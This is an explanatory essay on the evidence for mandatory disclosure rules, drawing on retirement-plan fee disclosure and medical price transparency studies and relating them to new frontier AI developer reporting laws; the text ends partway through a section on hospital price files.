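# Does mandatory disclosure work? Evidence from other fields and its bearing on frontier AI developers

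## How a disclosure rule is supposed to change decisions

Mandatory disclosure is regulation that requires a firm or person to reveal specified information but otherwise leaves them largely free to act as they like. A listed company must publish its accounts, a food manufacturer must print the sugar content on the packet, and a restaurant in Los Angeles must post its hygiene grade at the entrance. Legislators expect people who see the information to choose differently, and firms to improve in response. A disclosure regime is the legal duty together with its rules on who receives the information, what format it takes, how it is checked and what the penalties are. The discloser is the firm or person under the duty.

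Developers of the most capable AI models have recently become subject to disclosure laws. Few members of the public will read a technical report on a model's hazards, so the effect of these laws depends mostly on professional readers such as business customers, regulators and evaluators.

### Frontier models and the laws that cover them

A frontier model is generally one of the most capable AI models of its time. Legislators need a more precise definition, and most base it on the amount of computing used in training. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), first defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations.

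California's law has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers that earn more than $500 million a year, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has enacted a similar law, and its main addition is a mandatory audit by an independent third party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft safety notice that would require operators of systems above roughly 10^26 operations to take safety measures and submit the results. The EU AI Act requires model documentation for regulators and for firms that build on a model. CSIS's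 *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

### Two kinds of intermediary

An intermediary is a recipient who stands between the discloser and the people the rule is meant to protect. Some intermediaries choose on behalf of others, as when an employer picks a pension plan for its staff or a doctor picks a hospital for a patient. The AI equivalent is a company that selects one model for all its employees, or a downstream provider, a firm that builds its own product on another developer's model. In *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam advises companies that use frontier models to review their contracts with developers for safety and reporting obligations. A published report could matter during such a review.

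Other intermediaries interpret information and leave the choice to someone else. Financial analysts and credit raters do this for investors. For AI, the group includes independent evaluators, raters, journalists and, for much of their work, regulators. New York has set up an office to implement its act and a research centre at Binghamton University, and the two will review developers' safety frameworks together. The group also includes legislators. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, with government bodies checking companies' claims. On that view, a filing can succeed even if no customer reads it, provided it leads to a better law later.

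American mortgage lending is an example of intermediaries interpreting disclosed data for others. Since 1975 banks have had to disclose their home loans, and the data now break the loans down by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Applicants seldom look at the data. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) describes how community organisations, economists and regulators used them to document racial discrimination, and how advocacy groups then pressed individual banks and negotiated changes with them. The book also notes that intermediaries who choose for others may have different goals from the people they represent.

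### The chain from duty to decision

For a rule to work through its readers, six things have to happen in order.

1. The discloser meets the duty. Compliance means that the required document exists, is on time and covers the required items. It does not show that the content is true.
2. The content is true. Verification, a check by someone other than the discloser, supports this link. A legal ban on false statements helps too, but only as far as somebody is able to detect them.
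3. Someone reads it. People spend limited attention on any one choice. Los Angeles diners are likelier to use the grade at the restaurant door than an online database with much the same information, because the grade costs them nothing to find.
4. The reader can compare and act. Two reports that measure different things in different words are hard to set side by side. A machine-readable format, which lays information out by a fixed scheme so that software can extract it, lowers that cost. Timing matters as much: American employers must announce a mass layoff sixty days ahead, by which time workers can seldom change the decision.
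5. The reader has a reason to act. A hygiene grade is of little value in a town with one restaurant. Catastrophic risk from AI poses a harder version of the problem, since much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model, and a customer may see no benefit in paying more for a safer one.
6. The discloser responds. It must first notice that choices have changed and understand why. A cereal maker may blame a rival's advertising for a fall in sales when shoppers were in fact reading the sugar content. Car makers that do understand the signal may still need three or four years to redesign a vehicle.

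A disclosure rule can have a recipient effect, in which recipients change what they choose, or a discloser effect, in which disclosers change their own conduct because others will see the information. Either effect can occur without achieving the policy's aim. Fung and colleagues imagine shoppers who read a nutrition label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which changes their behaviour without reducing heart disease.

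Losses at the early links can quickly reduce a rule's effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 80% of disclosers comply, 70% of the filings are accurate, someone reads 30% of the accurate ones, and 20% of readers have both the ability and a reason to act, and change a choice as a result. Out of 1,000 filings due, 800 arrive, 560 are accurate, 168 are read and about 34, or 3.4%, change a choice.

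In the same example, the result would rise only to 4.2% if every discloser complied, but to 11.2% if someone read every accurate filing. Compliance is usually the easiest link for a regulator to count, but here perfecting it would raise the result less than perfecting any other link.

### Why the product can be too low

The calculation treats all readers alike, but in many markets some matter more than others. If one customer accounts for 40% of a developer's sales, its decision matters more than those of a hundred small customers, and the developer may change its product because that one customer reads the disclosure carefully. Economists have a related argument that a minority of informed buyers protects everyone else, because a seller that cannot tell who reads the terms has to offer good terms to all. This protection fails where the seller can tell its customers apart. For AI, this suggests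 that a large buyer could benefit every user by getting the developer to make its model safer, if the developer serves the same model to everybody, while a private contract clause would benefit only the buyer who negotiated it.

A disclosure rule can also work before anyone reads a report, because managers who worry about reputation may fix a problem before the first report appears. Sometimes preparing the document is enough. When American law made chief executives sign their companies' toxic pollution reports, some said that signing had made them attend to the total for the first time. The effect of anticipation also varies with the stakes. Fung and colleagues describe banks as giving little day-to-day attention to patterns in their lending data, but becoming highly sensitive to them when they want to merge, because a merger brings a review of their lending to poorer communities.

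### The sceptical case and the conditional case

Two American law professors have made the best-known argument that such chains nearly always break. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred disclosure mandates in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, and surveyed empirical studies of how mandates in many fields had performed. They conclude that success takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and recipients. Lawmakers cannot say how much information is enough, and each new scandal prompts them to add another item. The recipient often faces an unfamiliar decision, with little time and dozens of other disclosures competing for attention. They argue that better design would not solve these problems, because a document short enough to read usually leaves out what matters. Ben-Shahar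 (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed".

They argue that disclosure rules are harmful as well as wasteful. Required information crowds out information that people need more. Collecting data and drafting forms costs a small firm about as much as a large one, which favours large firms. A company that has handed over the correct form can defend a harsh contract term in court by arguing that the term was not hidden. And legislators who have passed a disclosure law may consider the problem dealt with and never attempt a harder remedy. This last point applies to frontier AI. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* contrasts California's law with an earlier bill that would have barred the release of models that failed defined safety tests. The governor vetoed that bill.

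It is less clear how widely the rest of the argument applies, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider aim it at rules for inexperienced people. They accept that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it, and that the Los Angeles restaurant grades seem to have changed both customers' choices and restaurants' hygiene. A procurement department or a safety regulator is more like these experts than like a patient reading a consent form.

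Their argument against intermediaries is brief and includes no measurements. They suggest that consumer watchdogs can get the information without a mandate, often rely on their own tests instead, and may publish results that are no easier to understand than the original. The mortgage data are a counterexample to at least the first of these points, since no community group could have assembled loan records by race and neighbourhood from the outside. AI falls in between, because an evaluator can test a model that is on sale but cannot see how the developer uses an unreleased one internally or what it decided after a worrying result. Developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before any law required them, but California's legislature gave the unevenness of those reports as a reason for the mandate.

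Fung and colleagues also began as sceptics, but when they examined fifteen American disclosure policies and three international ones, they found that some were costly failures and others were clearly effective. They argue that a policy works when the information becomes "embedded" in the routines people already use to make decisions. For that to happen, the information must meet three conditions. It must be useful for something the reader wants to achieve, fit the reader's habits by arriving in a usable format at the time and place of the choice, and be understandable. The same three conditions apply to the discloser, who must care about the readers' response, be able to act on it and interpret it correctly.

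Fung and colleagues rated only two of the eight policies they compared in most detail as highly embedded in the decisions of both users and disclosers: restaurant grades and corporate financial disclosure. A restaurant grade is a single letter, while company accounts are long and technical, and most investors cannot read them unaided. But brokers, analysts and fund managers interpret the accounts for them, and executives watch the share price closely enough to notice how investors react. Complexity did not stop disclosure from working where skilled readers had a reason to interpret it. Toxic pollution data scored low for ordinary residents, though environmental groups and regulators used them. The ratings are the researchers' judgement of the studies available in 2007 and describe each regime as a whole, so they are better evidence about which conditions matter than about how large any effect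 was.

The two camps agree more than their titles suggest. Both think a long document handed to a busy layperson will probably fail, and both admire the restaurant grades. They disagree about how often the right conditions can be arranged and whether professional readers depend on mandated data. How long a rule has been in force may also matter. Graham returned to the subject in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, after the first wave of AI commitments in 2023, and warned that disclosure can take years or decades to make products safer. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first provide for standardised reports, and they left out railroads and banks. Accountants, auditors and rating agencies developed around the requirement and gained an interest in keeping it sound, and successive crises led Congress to strengthen it. The AI laws may change too, so an evaluation after one year would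 cover only their first version.

### What different studies can show

Disclosure can have an effect even when it is not enough to prevent a problem. Sceptics of AI disclosure often point to outcomes, such as the failure of financial disclosure to prevent the crash of 2008 and of nutrition labels to end obesity, as the Stanford essay observes. But nobody knows how bad the crash would have been, or how common obesity would be, without disclosure. Researchers use study designs to estimate these differences, and three designs supply most of the evidence on disclosure rules.

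In a randomised trial, researchers give the information to some randomly chosen recipients and withhold it from the others. The two groups are alike on average, so a later difference in their choices is very probably due to the information. This is the best available test of a recipient effect. It usually reveals little about discloser effects, because the firms publish the same thing and face the same law whichever group a reader is in. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, the law professor Richard Craswell argues that the test of a rule's success should depend on its aim. If the aim is static, meaning that the rule should help people choose among existing products, a trial in which nobody chooses differently counts heavily against it. If the aim is dynamic, meaning that the rule should improve the products, it could still be working despite that result.

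A before-and-after comparison measures the same thing before and after a rule takes effect. It needs no control group and can capture recipient and discloser effects together, but it also captures everything else that changed in the meantime, which in AI is a great deal. Disclosure rules pose a particular problem because they can change how much gets reported. If reported incidents rise after a reporting law takes effect, the models may have become more dangerous, or developers may simply have started to report incidents they used to keep to themselves. Leuz and Wysocki (2016), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, list measuring outcomes among the main difficulties even in research on company accounts, where the data are far richer.

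A difference-in-differences comparison adds a group that the rule does not cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complaints about a product fall from 60 to 45 in states with a disclosure rule and from 50 to 42 in states without one. Complaints fell by 15 in the first group and 8 in the second, so the rule's estimated effect is a reduction of 7. The method removes any trend common to both groups. It assumes that complaints in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by checking earlier years, but they cannot prove it.

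This last method is hard to apply to frontier AI. A developer that changes a model because of California's law will normally serve the same model in Texas, so Texas is no longer an unaffected comparison. Developers below the legal threshold are exempt from the rule, but they are a poor comparison because they differ from the largest developers in resources, customers and the risks their models pose. And if firms improve their practices while a bill is still under debate, the "before" figures already include part of the effect, so the estimate comes out too small.

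## Retirement plan fees disclosed to employers

Federal law requires American employers that set up retirement plans to choose carefully on behalf of their staff. Since 2012, the firms that run these plans have had to tell employers what they earn from the plans. Few disclosure rules have had a better chance of working, because the recipient is a business, the information is a price, and the employer's legal duty gives it a reason to use that information.

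These retirement plans are usually 401(k)s. Workers put part of their pay into individual accounts, and employers often contribute too. Each worker divides the money among a menu of investment funds. *Out of Sight No More?* (Kronlund, Pool and colleagues, 2020) cites an industry count of $6.2 trillion in such plans at the end of 2019. The employer is responsible for the menu, but most employers rely on an outside service provider, which keeps the accounts and often also advises on which funds to offer.

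### How part of the price stayed hidden

Service providers earn money from a plan in two ways. A direct fee comes out of the plan's assets, as a percentage, a fixed sum per worker, or both. An indirect fee comes from a third party, usually a mutual fund the plan offers. The fund charges its investors a yearly fee and passes some of it to the provider, an arrangement called revenue sharing. Workers bear the cost of both, but only the direct fee is easy to recognize as a charge.

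Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan holds $8 million. The provider charges the plan $8,000 a year, and the plan's investment funds pay the provider another 0.25% of assets, or $20,000. An employer that looks only at the direct charge sees less than a third of what the provider earns from the plan.

Revenue sharing may simply cover a provider's cost of tracking hundreds of small accounts, which saves the fund that work. But it also gives the provider a reason to recommend funds that pay it more. Badoer, Costello and James (2018), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, draw on an economic model in which buyers differ in how much they suspect this. Wary buyers discount advice from someone who takes commissions, so the provider does best by charging them a flat fee. Trusting buyers do not adjust, so the provider can earn more from them through commissions. The researchers expected large employers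 to be the wary ones, since checking a provider's fees has a fixed cost that a large plan can spread over more money.

Some of the information was already on file with the Department of Labor, because from 2009 employers with more than 100 people in their plan had to report direct and indirect fees each year. Yet Badoer and colleagues cite survey evidence suggesting that many employers did not know whether their provider had a revenue-sharing deal. One explanation they offer is that employers left the provider to complete the form. If so, these employers had not read the reports that the law required them to file.

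### The two duties of 2012

The first new rule took effect on 1 July 2012 and covers what providers tell employers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires any covered provider that expects at least $1,000 from a plan to describe in writing its services and all its direct and indirect compensation. For indirect fees, the provider must name the payer and explain the arrangement. A provider that keeps the plan's accounts without an explicit charge must still estimate what that work costs the plan. Providers must give employers this information reasonably in advance of the contract and disclose most later changes within 60 days.

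A provider may state a fee as a formula or a percentage instead of a dollar amount, and may spread the information over several documents. The Department of Labor's *Final Regulation Relating to Service Provider Disclosures Under Section 408(b)(2)* (2012) includes a sample guide to help employers find each item, but its use is voluntary. The National Law Review reported that the Department later proposed requiring a guide when the disclosures filled more than one document or exceeded a page limit. Ten years after the rule took effect, the paragraph of the regulation set aside for that requirement was still blank.

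The second rule, *Fiduciary requirements for disclosure in participant-directed individual account plans* (eCFR), covers what employers tell workers and sets a much stricter format. At least once a year, each worker must receive a chart comparing the plan's funds. It shows each fund's yearly cost as a percentage and in dollars per $1,000 invested, along with its returns over one, five and ten years and those of a comparable market index. In the Department's model form, one hypothetical fund costs $1.80 per $1,000 and another $24.50, a gap that readers can see without knowing what an expense ratio is. Workers learn less about revenue sharing, because the quarterly statement must disclose whether fund charges paid some of the plan's running costs but need not give the amount.

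### What employers paid before and after

Badoer and colleagues used the yearly reports to the Department of Labor to compare fees before and after the rules. The reporting form did not change in 2012, so fees were measured the same way in both periods. The sample covers 39,519 plans with at least 100 participants from 2010 to 2014, excluding 2012. Half the yearly reports come from plans holding less than about $8 million. The researchers compared each plan with itself over time and adjusted for changes in its assets, membership and other features. They needed to adjust for assets because a fixed fee becomes a smaller percentage of assets when markets rise.

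Before the rules, providers earned an average of $22 a year in direct fees and $9 in indirect fees for every $10,000 in a plan. Indirect fees fell by about a third afterwards. The table shows the estimated changes for four equal groups of plans, in dollars a year per $10,000. The researchers estimated each column separately, so the first two do not add up exactly to the third.

| Plans by size | Average assets before 2012 | Indirect fees | Direct fees | Total fees |
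|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | $1.6 million | −$5.00 | no change | −$5.10 |
| Second quarter | $4.6 million | −$4.30 | +$1.10 | −$3.10 |
| Third quarter | $10.7 million | −$2.90 | +$1.50 | −$1.30 |
| Largest quarter | $175.8 million | −$1.60 | +$1.20 | −$0.30 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Large plans mostly swapped one kind of fee for the other, but total fees in the smaller half of plans fell by about $4.30 per $10,000, or 10%. The version published in a finance journal, *I can see clearly now* (Badoer, Costello and James, 2020), reports the same pattern. This fits the idea that large employers already knew what they were paying, while small ones found out in 2012. The savings are modest, at roughly $830 a year for a typical plan in the smallest quarter, or about $7 for each worker with an account.

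These estimates have two weaknesses. About 40% of the yearly reports gave indirect fees only as a formula, with no dollar amount, so the totals for those plans omit indirect fees. The researchers found similar results when they excluded those plans. The second weakness is more serious. The rules covered every plan at once, so small plans can be compared only with large ones, and anything else that lowered fees mainly at small plans would look like an effect of disclosure.

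For a cleaner comparison, Badoer and colleagues looked at share classes of mutual funds. A fund can sell the same portfolio in several classes with different fees, some for retirement plans and some for ordinary investors, whom the new rules did not affect. The number of new retirement classes almost tripled between 2011 and 2012, and most of the growth was in classes with a low "12b-1 fee", a yearly charge that funds often use to pay for revenue sharing. There was no similar increase in new low-fee classes for ordinary investors. Monthly flows into high-fee retirement classes also fell by about 1.2% of their assets, relative to the pattern among ordinary investors.

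The researchers then repeated the flow test with false start dates. A false start in 2010 produced no effect, but false starts in 2011 and 2013 produced effects that were mostly weaker than the real one. Both tests include data from 2012 itself, so some overlap was likely. Still, the change looks more like an adjustment over several years than a sudden break.

Finally, the researchers read the menus of 400 plans by hand, because employers don't file their fund lists in a standard format that software can read. Large employers were already adding funds with lower 12b-1 fees than their existing funds before 2012, but small employers began doing so only after 2012. The funds small employers added then were about $5 per $10,000 cheaper, relative to the funds already on their menus, than those they had added before. This is the most direct evidence that employers themselves changed their choices,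 but the sample is small, and the researchers often had to use a fund's average fee because the employer had not recorded which share class it held.

### What workers did with the chart

Sceptics expect disclosure to fail for recipients like workers. *Are Enhanced Fee Disclosure Rules Associated with Lower Fees?* (Shelton, 2018) cites a 2016 survey of 3,000 workers in which only 25% of those with a plan said they had read and understood a fee disclosure. Earlier research had also found that retirement savers rarely move their money.

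Kronlund and colleagues nevertheless found that workers moved money out of higher-cost funds after the reform. They collected the menus and balances of about 1,400 plans a year from 2010 to 2013, covering $1.3 trillion and some 18 million workers. They left out target-date funds, which adjust to a worker's retirement date, because employers often make these the default for people who choose nothing. After the reform, a fund whose yearly cost was 0.36 percentage points higher lost an extra 0.17 percentage points of the plan's assets each year, or about 6% of the median fund's 2.9% share. The chance that workers would take more out of such a fund than they put in rose by 8 percentage points. The cheapest fund on a menu gained more than its price alone would predict, as one might expect if workers scan a chart for the lowest number.

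Several checks support disclosure as the cause. The researchers ran the same test on nine earlier four-year periods and found no change as large. They also looked at mutual funds in general, about a third of which appeared on at least one menu in their sample. Investors became more sensitive to fees in the funds that depended most on 401(k) money, while sensitivity did not change in funds that appeared on none of the sampled menus. A general turn against expensive funds would have affected both groups. Some funds in the second group probably appeared on menus outside the sample, which would make the measured difference too small.

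The survey and the money flows are compatible, because a minority of readers with large accounts can move a lot of money. The response was stronger in plans where workers contributed more, and weaker in plans with more than about 24 funds, where a chart is harder to take in. The researchers estimated savings of roughly $490 million a year across their sample, or $3.80 per $10,000, which is close to what Badoer and colleagues found for small employers.

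The chart also had unintended effects. Workers paid more attention to the previous year's returns, which are a poor guide to future returns. Where the funds on offer were expensive, workers moved slightly more money into their employer's shares. These usually carry no fee, but they make a worker's savings depend on the same company as the worker's job.

Kronlund and colleagues found that employers did not remove costly funds any faster after 2012. This seems to conflict with the findings from the 400 menus, but the plans they studied were large, holding $799 million on average. Badoer and colleagues also found no change in the fees of funds that large employers added. The evidence that employers responded comes almost entirely from small plans.

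### Lawsuits and the longer fall in fees

People in the industry give disclosure less credit. *401(k) Plans* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, draws on interviews with 13 groups of providers, employers, researchers and consultants. Four said that some employers had not been fully aware of what they paid before the rules, and five said that the disclosures helped employers manage their plans. Five thought small employers had gained more than large ones, which could usually get the figures anyway. These answers agree with the fee data, but 10 of the 13 groups did not believe that the rules had measurably helped to lower fees. They pointed to better technology, competition among providers and, most often, lawsuits. The groups were not a representative sample, and interviews cannot measure an effect of a few dollars per $10,000,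 so their doubts are stronger evidence about the long decline in fees than about the changes around 2012.

Fees were already falling. Shelton tracked total plan fees, a broader measure that includes the cost of managing the investments, in a database of 26,000 company plans. In preliminary results, these fees fell by $10 to $20 per $10,000 between 2010 and 2012, several times the effect that Badoer and colleagues attribute to the rules. After 2012 they fell more slowly and for a time rose. The earlier decline may have had little to do with disclosure, or firms may have acted early, since the Department had published both rules in 2010. Early action would make Badoer and colleagues' estimates too small, while other causes could make them too large.

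Lawsuits are harder to separate from disclosure than technology is. Workers can sue an employer for letting them pay unreasonable fees, and six of GAO's groups said that employers choose cheap funds partly to avoid being sued. Three groups added that the disclosures may contribute to lawsuits, and one explained that lawyers can now find fee information more easily. An employer that switches to a cheaper fund for fear of a lawsuit may therefore be responding to disclosure indirectly. Comparing retirement and ordinary share classes does not separate the two effects, because suits under pension law, like the disclosures, affect only the retirement side. One reason to doubt that lawsuits explain everything is that the savings were at small plans, although Badoer and colleagues expected large plans to face the greater legal risk.

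### What the legal duty adds

An employer has little commercial reason to study fees that its workers pay, but pension law gives it a legal one. An employer that controls a plan is a fiduciary, meaning that it must act prudently and solely in the interest of the plan's members, and it may pay a provider no more than a reasonable amount. The 2012 rule extends this duty by requiring an employer that discovers missing information to request it in writing. If the provider refuses or does not supply the information within 90 days, the employer must notify the Department of Labor and decide whether to keep the provider. If the information concerns future services and still does not arrive promptly, the employer must end the contract. An employer that takes none of these steps can lose its legal protection.

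This gives employers a role in enforcement, and compliance appears to be high. From 2018 to 2023, the Department's web portal received one complaint that a provider had failed to disclose its fees, and the Department found that the provider had complied. The low number of complaints could also mean that employers seldom check for missing information, but the Department told GAO that its own investigations had found no significant non-compliance either.

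The duty also changes the effect of disclosure in court. An employer that has received the fee figures can hardly claim that it didn't know them, whereas Ben-Shahar and Schneider feared that disclosure would shield companies.

No study has compared employers that have this duty with employers that do not, so nobody can say how much of the response it caused. The duty alone was not enough, because employers had it for decades before 2012 while many remained unaware of revenue sharing. Having the fees on file with the government was not enough either. Small employers changed their menus after the information came to them directly. They received it before they signed or renewed a contract, and they had to judge whether the price was reasonable. Eight of GAO's groups also said that most employers use an adviser or consultant to help them understand the documents.

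A company choosing an AI model is less able to act on what it reads than an employer choosing a retirement plan. California's frontier AI law does not require customers to read developers' safety reports or reject an unsafe model. Those reports also contain nothing as easy to compare as a fee. Fund companies also had an unusually easy way to respond, because a new share class lowers the visible fee without changing the investments inside it. A developer whose customers objected to a safety risk would have to change the model or the way it is used.

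## Medical prices shown to doctors and published as data files

An employer that chooses a retirement plan receives its price. In American medicine, a doctor often chooses the test or drug but does not pay for it and may not know what it costs. Some hospitals display the price on the screen where the doctor places an order, so the doctor sees it when choosing, without having to look for it. Federal rules also require hospitals and insurers to publish their negotiated prices as data files that anyone can download, but using these files takes software, time and a reason to look.

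### A fee beside the laboratory order

By some estimates, nearly 30% of laboratory testing in the United States is wasteful. Sedrak, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of a Price Transparency Intervention in the Electronic Health Record*, tested whether showing prices to doctors would reduce this waste. Their trial, called PRICE, ran in three Philadelphia hospitals and covered 98,529 patients and 142,921 admissions. The researchers randomly assigned 30 groups of tests to show a fee on the ordering screen and 30 to show none. The fee was the amount that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, allows for the test. They compared a year with the fees displayed to the year before.

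Showing the fees did not reduce orders. After adjusting for time trends and differences between patients, Sedrak and colleagues found that orders for the priced tests rose by 0.05 per patient per day relative to the unpriced ones. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects most compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 0.002 to a rise of 0.09, which almost rules out a useful reduction. The fees associated with those orders did not change significantly either. The number of priced tests that laboratories performed rose slightly, by 0.08 per patient per day.

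Results differed somewhat between groups of patients and tests. Among patients who spent time in intensive care, orders for priced tests fell by 0.16 per day, while among other patients they rose by 0.13. Orders fell by 0.01 for the most expensive quarter of tests and rose by 0.03 for the cheapest quarter. The researchers called these comparisons exploratory, and only the rise outside intensive care was clearly larger than chance could explain. A plausible explanation for the pattern by price is that some staff had overestimated the cost of cheap tests, so accurate information would have removed a reason to order fewer of them.

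The trial randomised tests rather than doctors, so the same doctor saw fees for some tests and not for others. If seeing fees had made doctors more frugal in general, orders would have fallen in both groups and the comparison between them would not have shown the effect. But Sedrak and colleagues found that orders barely changed in either group.

### Trials that found a reduction

An earlier trial at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore had almost the same design but a different result. In *Impact of Providing Fee Data on Laboratory Test Ordering*, Feldman, Shihab and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 61 tests to show the Medicare fee or not, and compared six months of ordering with the same months a year before. Orders for priced tests fell from 3.72 to 3.40 per patient per day, or 8.6%, while orders for unpriced tests rose from 1.15 to 1.22. Some doctors may have switched from priced tests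 to unpriced ones, but that cannot explain most of the fall, because total orders still dropped by about 5%.

Those starting figures also show a weakness in the trial, because chance had put most of the commonly ordered tests in the priced group. Anything else that reduced routine testing that year would look like an effect of showing the fees. PRICE is the stronger trial because it lasted twice as long, covered three hospitals, and compared two groups whose orders had followed similar trends beforehand.

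Still, other studies have found reductions like the one in Baltimore. *The effect of displaying laboratory test prices on physicians' ordering behaviour* (Roedbro and Jervelund, 2025) cites two earlier reviews, mostly of American studies, in which 10 of 15 and 7 of 9 studies found significant reductions in orders or costs. It also reviews five European studies, all of which found reductions. But most of the five only compared a department before and after prices were displayed, and the effect seemed to fade. Studies that ran for two months found reductions of roughly 11% to 22%, while the two longer ones found 4% to 6%.

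Counting significant results can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Roedbro and Jervelund list a Dutch study of general practitioners as showing a significant 6.1% fall in tests. But that study, *Effect of a price display intervention on laboratory test ordering behavior*, concludes that the change in total orders was not statistically significant and finds a clear decrease only in a subgroup. *The effectiveness of interventions to improve laboratory requesting patterns* summarises another primary-care study, in which orders fell for 5 of 27 tests, by 1% to 2.6%. Only one of those five was among the six more expensive tests. It seems that displaying a fee sometimes reduces testing a little, and that better studies tend to find smaller effects.

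### Drug costs shown with a cheaper alternative

Prescribing tools have a better record. A real-time prescription benefit tool looks up the patient's insurance while the doctor is writing a prescription and estimates what the patient will pay at the pharmacy. *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates* (Ying, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that also shows the doctor up to three cheaper options, which may be an equivalent drug, a larger supply or a mail-order pharmacy. This version displays information only when the prescription costs the patient at least $5 and an alternative would save at least $3 a month.

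Desai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Real-time Prescription Benefit Recommendations on Patient Out-of-Pocket Costs*, randomly assigned some medical practices at a New York health system to receive a real-time prescription benefit tool. Where a cheaper alternative existed, the tool lowered patients' costs by 11.2%, and by 38.9% for the most expensive drug classes. The unadjusted difference was larger, at $39.90 a month with the tool and $67.80 without it, but the practices in the two groups differed in size and specialty, so the adjusted estimate of 11.2% is more reliable.

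A later analysis of the same trial by Ying and colleagues found that patients were no more likely overall to collect their medicines. For the costliest quarter of drug classes, however, the share of prescriptions filled rose by 14.5 percentage points, and by about 30 points among patients from the poorest areas. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the costliest group included only 1,814 prescriptions, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

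The tool is limited by how rarely it can suggest an alternative. Desai and colleagues report that only 4.2% of prescriptions in the original trial had a qualifying one. If those prescriptions cost about as much as the rest, an 11.2% saving on them would reduce patients' total drug costs by only about 0.5%. This may help explain why a study of 2.8 million older Americans, reported by Drug Topics, found no change in drug spending in the first year after a national software vendor introduced such a tool. The study's researchers thought that doctors had probably underused it.

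Since 2021, the law has required Medicare's drug plans to supply real-time prescription benefit tools, but hospitals don't have to install them, as Klebanoff, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Adoption Among US Hospitals*. About two-thirds of hospitals have done so.

### Why the results differ

The three trials differ in what they showed and whose money was at stake.

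| Trial | What the screen showed | Who would mostly save | Was a cheaper option visible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRICE | Medicare fee | Hospital or insurer | Not as part of the display | No reduction in orders |
| Johns Hopkins | Medicare fee | Hospital or insurer | For at least one common test | 8.6% fewer orders |
| New York drug tool | The patient's own cost | Patient | Yes, up to three | 11.2% lower patient cost |

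Doctors may care more about what patients pay than about what hospitals or insurers pay. That would fit the large effect on expensive drugs and the weak effect on expensive laboratory tests. It cannot explain why the two laboratory trials had different results, since both displayed the same kind of fee.

The PRICE researchers' most developed explanation is timing. At one of their hospitals, 91% of trainee doctors blamed unnecessary tests on the habit of entering a repeating daily order on the day of admission. A doctor who does this sees the fee on the first day, when the test is probably justified, but not on the fifth, when it may no longer be. Orders did fall in intensive care, where patients' conditions change quickly, so staff are less likely to rely on repeating orders and probably saw the fees more often. This fits the explanation well, but the trial did not vary when doctors saw the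 fees, so it remains a hypothesis.

Whether doctors have a cheaper alternative probably matters too. At Johns Hopkins, doctors could compare the prices of a blood count with and without an extra breakdown of white cells. Orders for the more expensive version fell, and Medical Xpress (2013) reports that orders for the cheaper one did not rise to match. Feldman interprets this to mean that the prices also persuaded some doctors to test less often. The New York tool let the prescriber select the cheaper option on the spot. But it also showed the patient's own cost and appeared only when there was money to save, and no trial has varied these features one at a time.

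For AI, the nearest equivalent to showing doctors prices would be showing a company's engineers a safety result beside each model in the menu they choose from, along with a safer model that could do the same job. A safety report on a developer's website is much more like the price files that American hospitals publish.

### What hospitals and insurers must publish

American hospitals negotiate separate prices with each insurer and long treated them as trade secrets. Since 1 January 2021, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has required hospitals to post these prices online. The hospital industry's association sued to stop the rule and lost.

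The main document is a machine-readable file covering every item and service the hospital sells. GAO's *Health Care Transparency* (2024) lists the five kinds of price it must contain, along with billing codes and descriptions. With invented figures, the entry for a knee scan might look like this:

- a list price of $2,400, which few people pay
- a cash price of $900 for patients without insurance
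- the price negotiated with each insurer's plan, say $700 for one and $1,300 for another
- the lowest negotiated price, $700
- the highest negotiated price, $1,300

Hospitals must also give patients a simpler display of prices for at least 300 "shoppable" services, which are ones people can plan ahead, such as a colonoscopy. They can instead offer an online calculator that estimates the patient's share of the cost. Since January 2022, many health plans have also had to publish files of the prices they have negotiated with hospitals and other providers. The same price may therefore be published by both the hospital and the health plan.

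### Why nobody could compare the early files

CMS at first let each hospital design its own file. GAO interviewed 16 organisations that represented users of the data or knew how people used it, and many described the same obstacles. Files were hard to find, and some required a password. Some hospitals put information in columns that others put in rows. Some files left out the billing codes, so users had to guess whether two differently worded descriptions meant the same operation. Others did not make clear which insurer's plan a price belonged to. Software could open these files but could not match the contents of one with another, a problem that shared tags are meant to solve in company accounts.

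Even a tidy file could be misleading, because one hospital may quote a price for a whole stay and another a price per day. Some contracts set a percentage of the hospital's list prices or a formula instead of a dollar price. Hospitals often left the price cells for these contracts blank or wrote "n/a", so a reader could not tell whether the price was missing or the hospital did not offer the service. Some prices were plainly wrong, including knee replacements at over $1 million.

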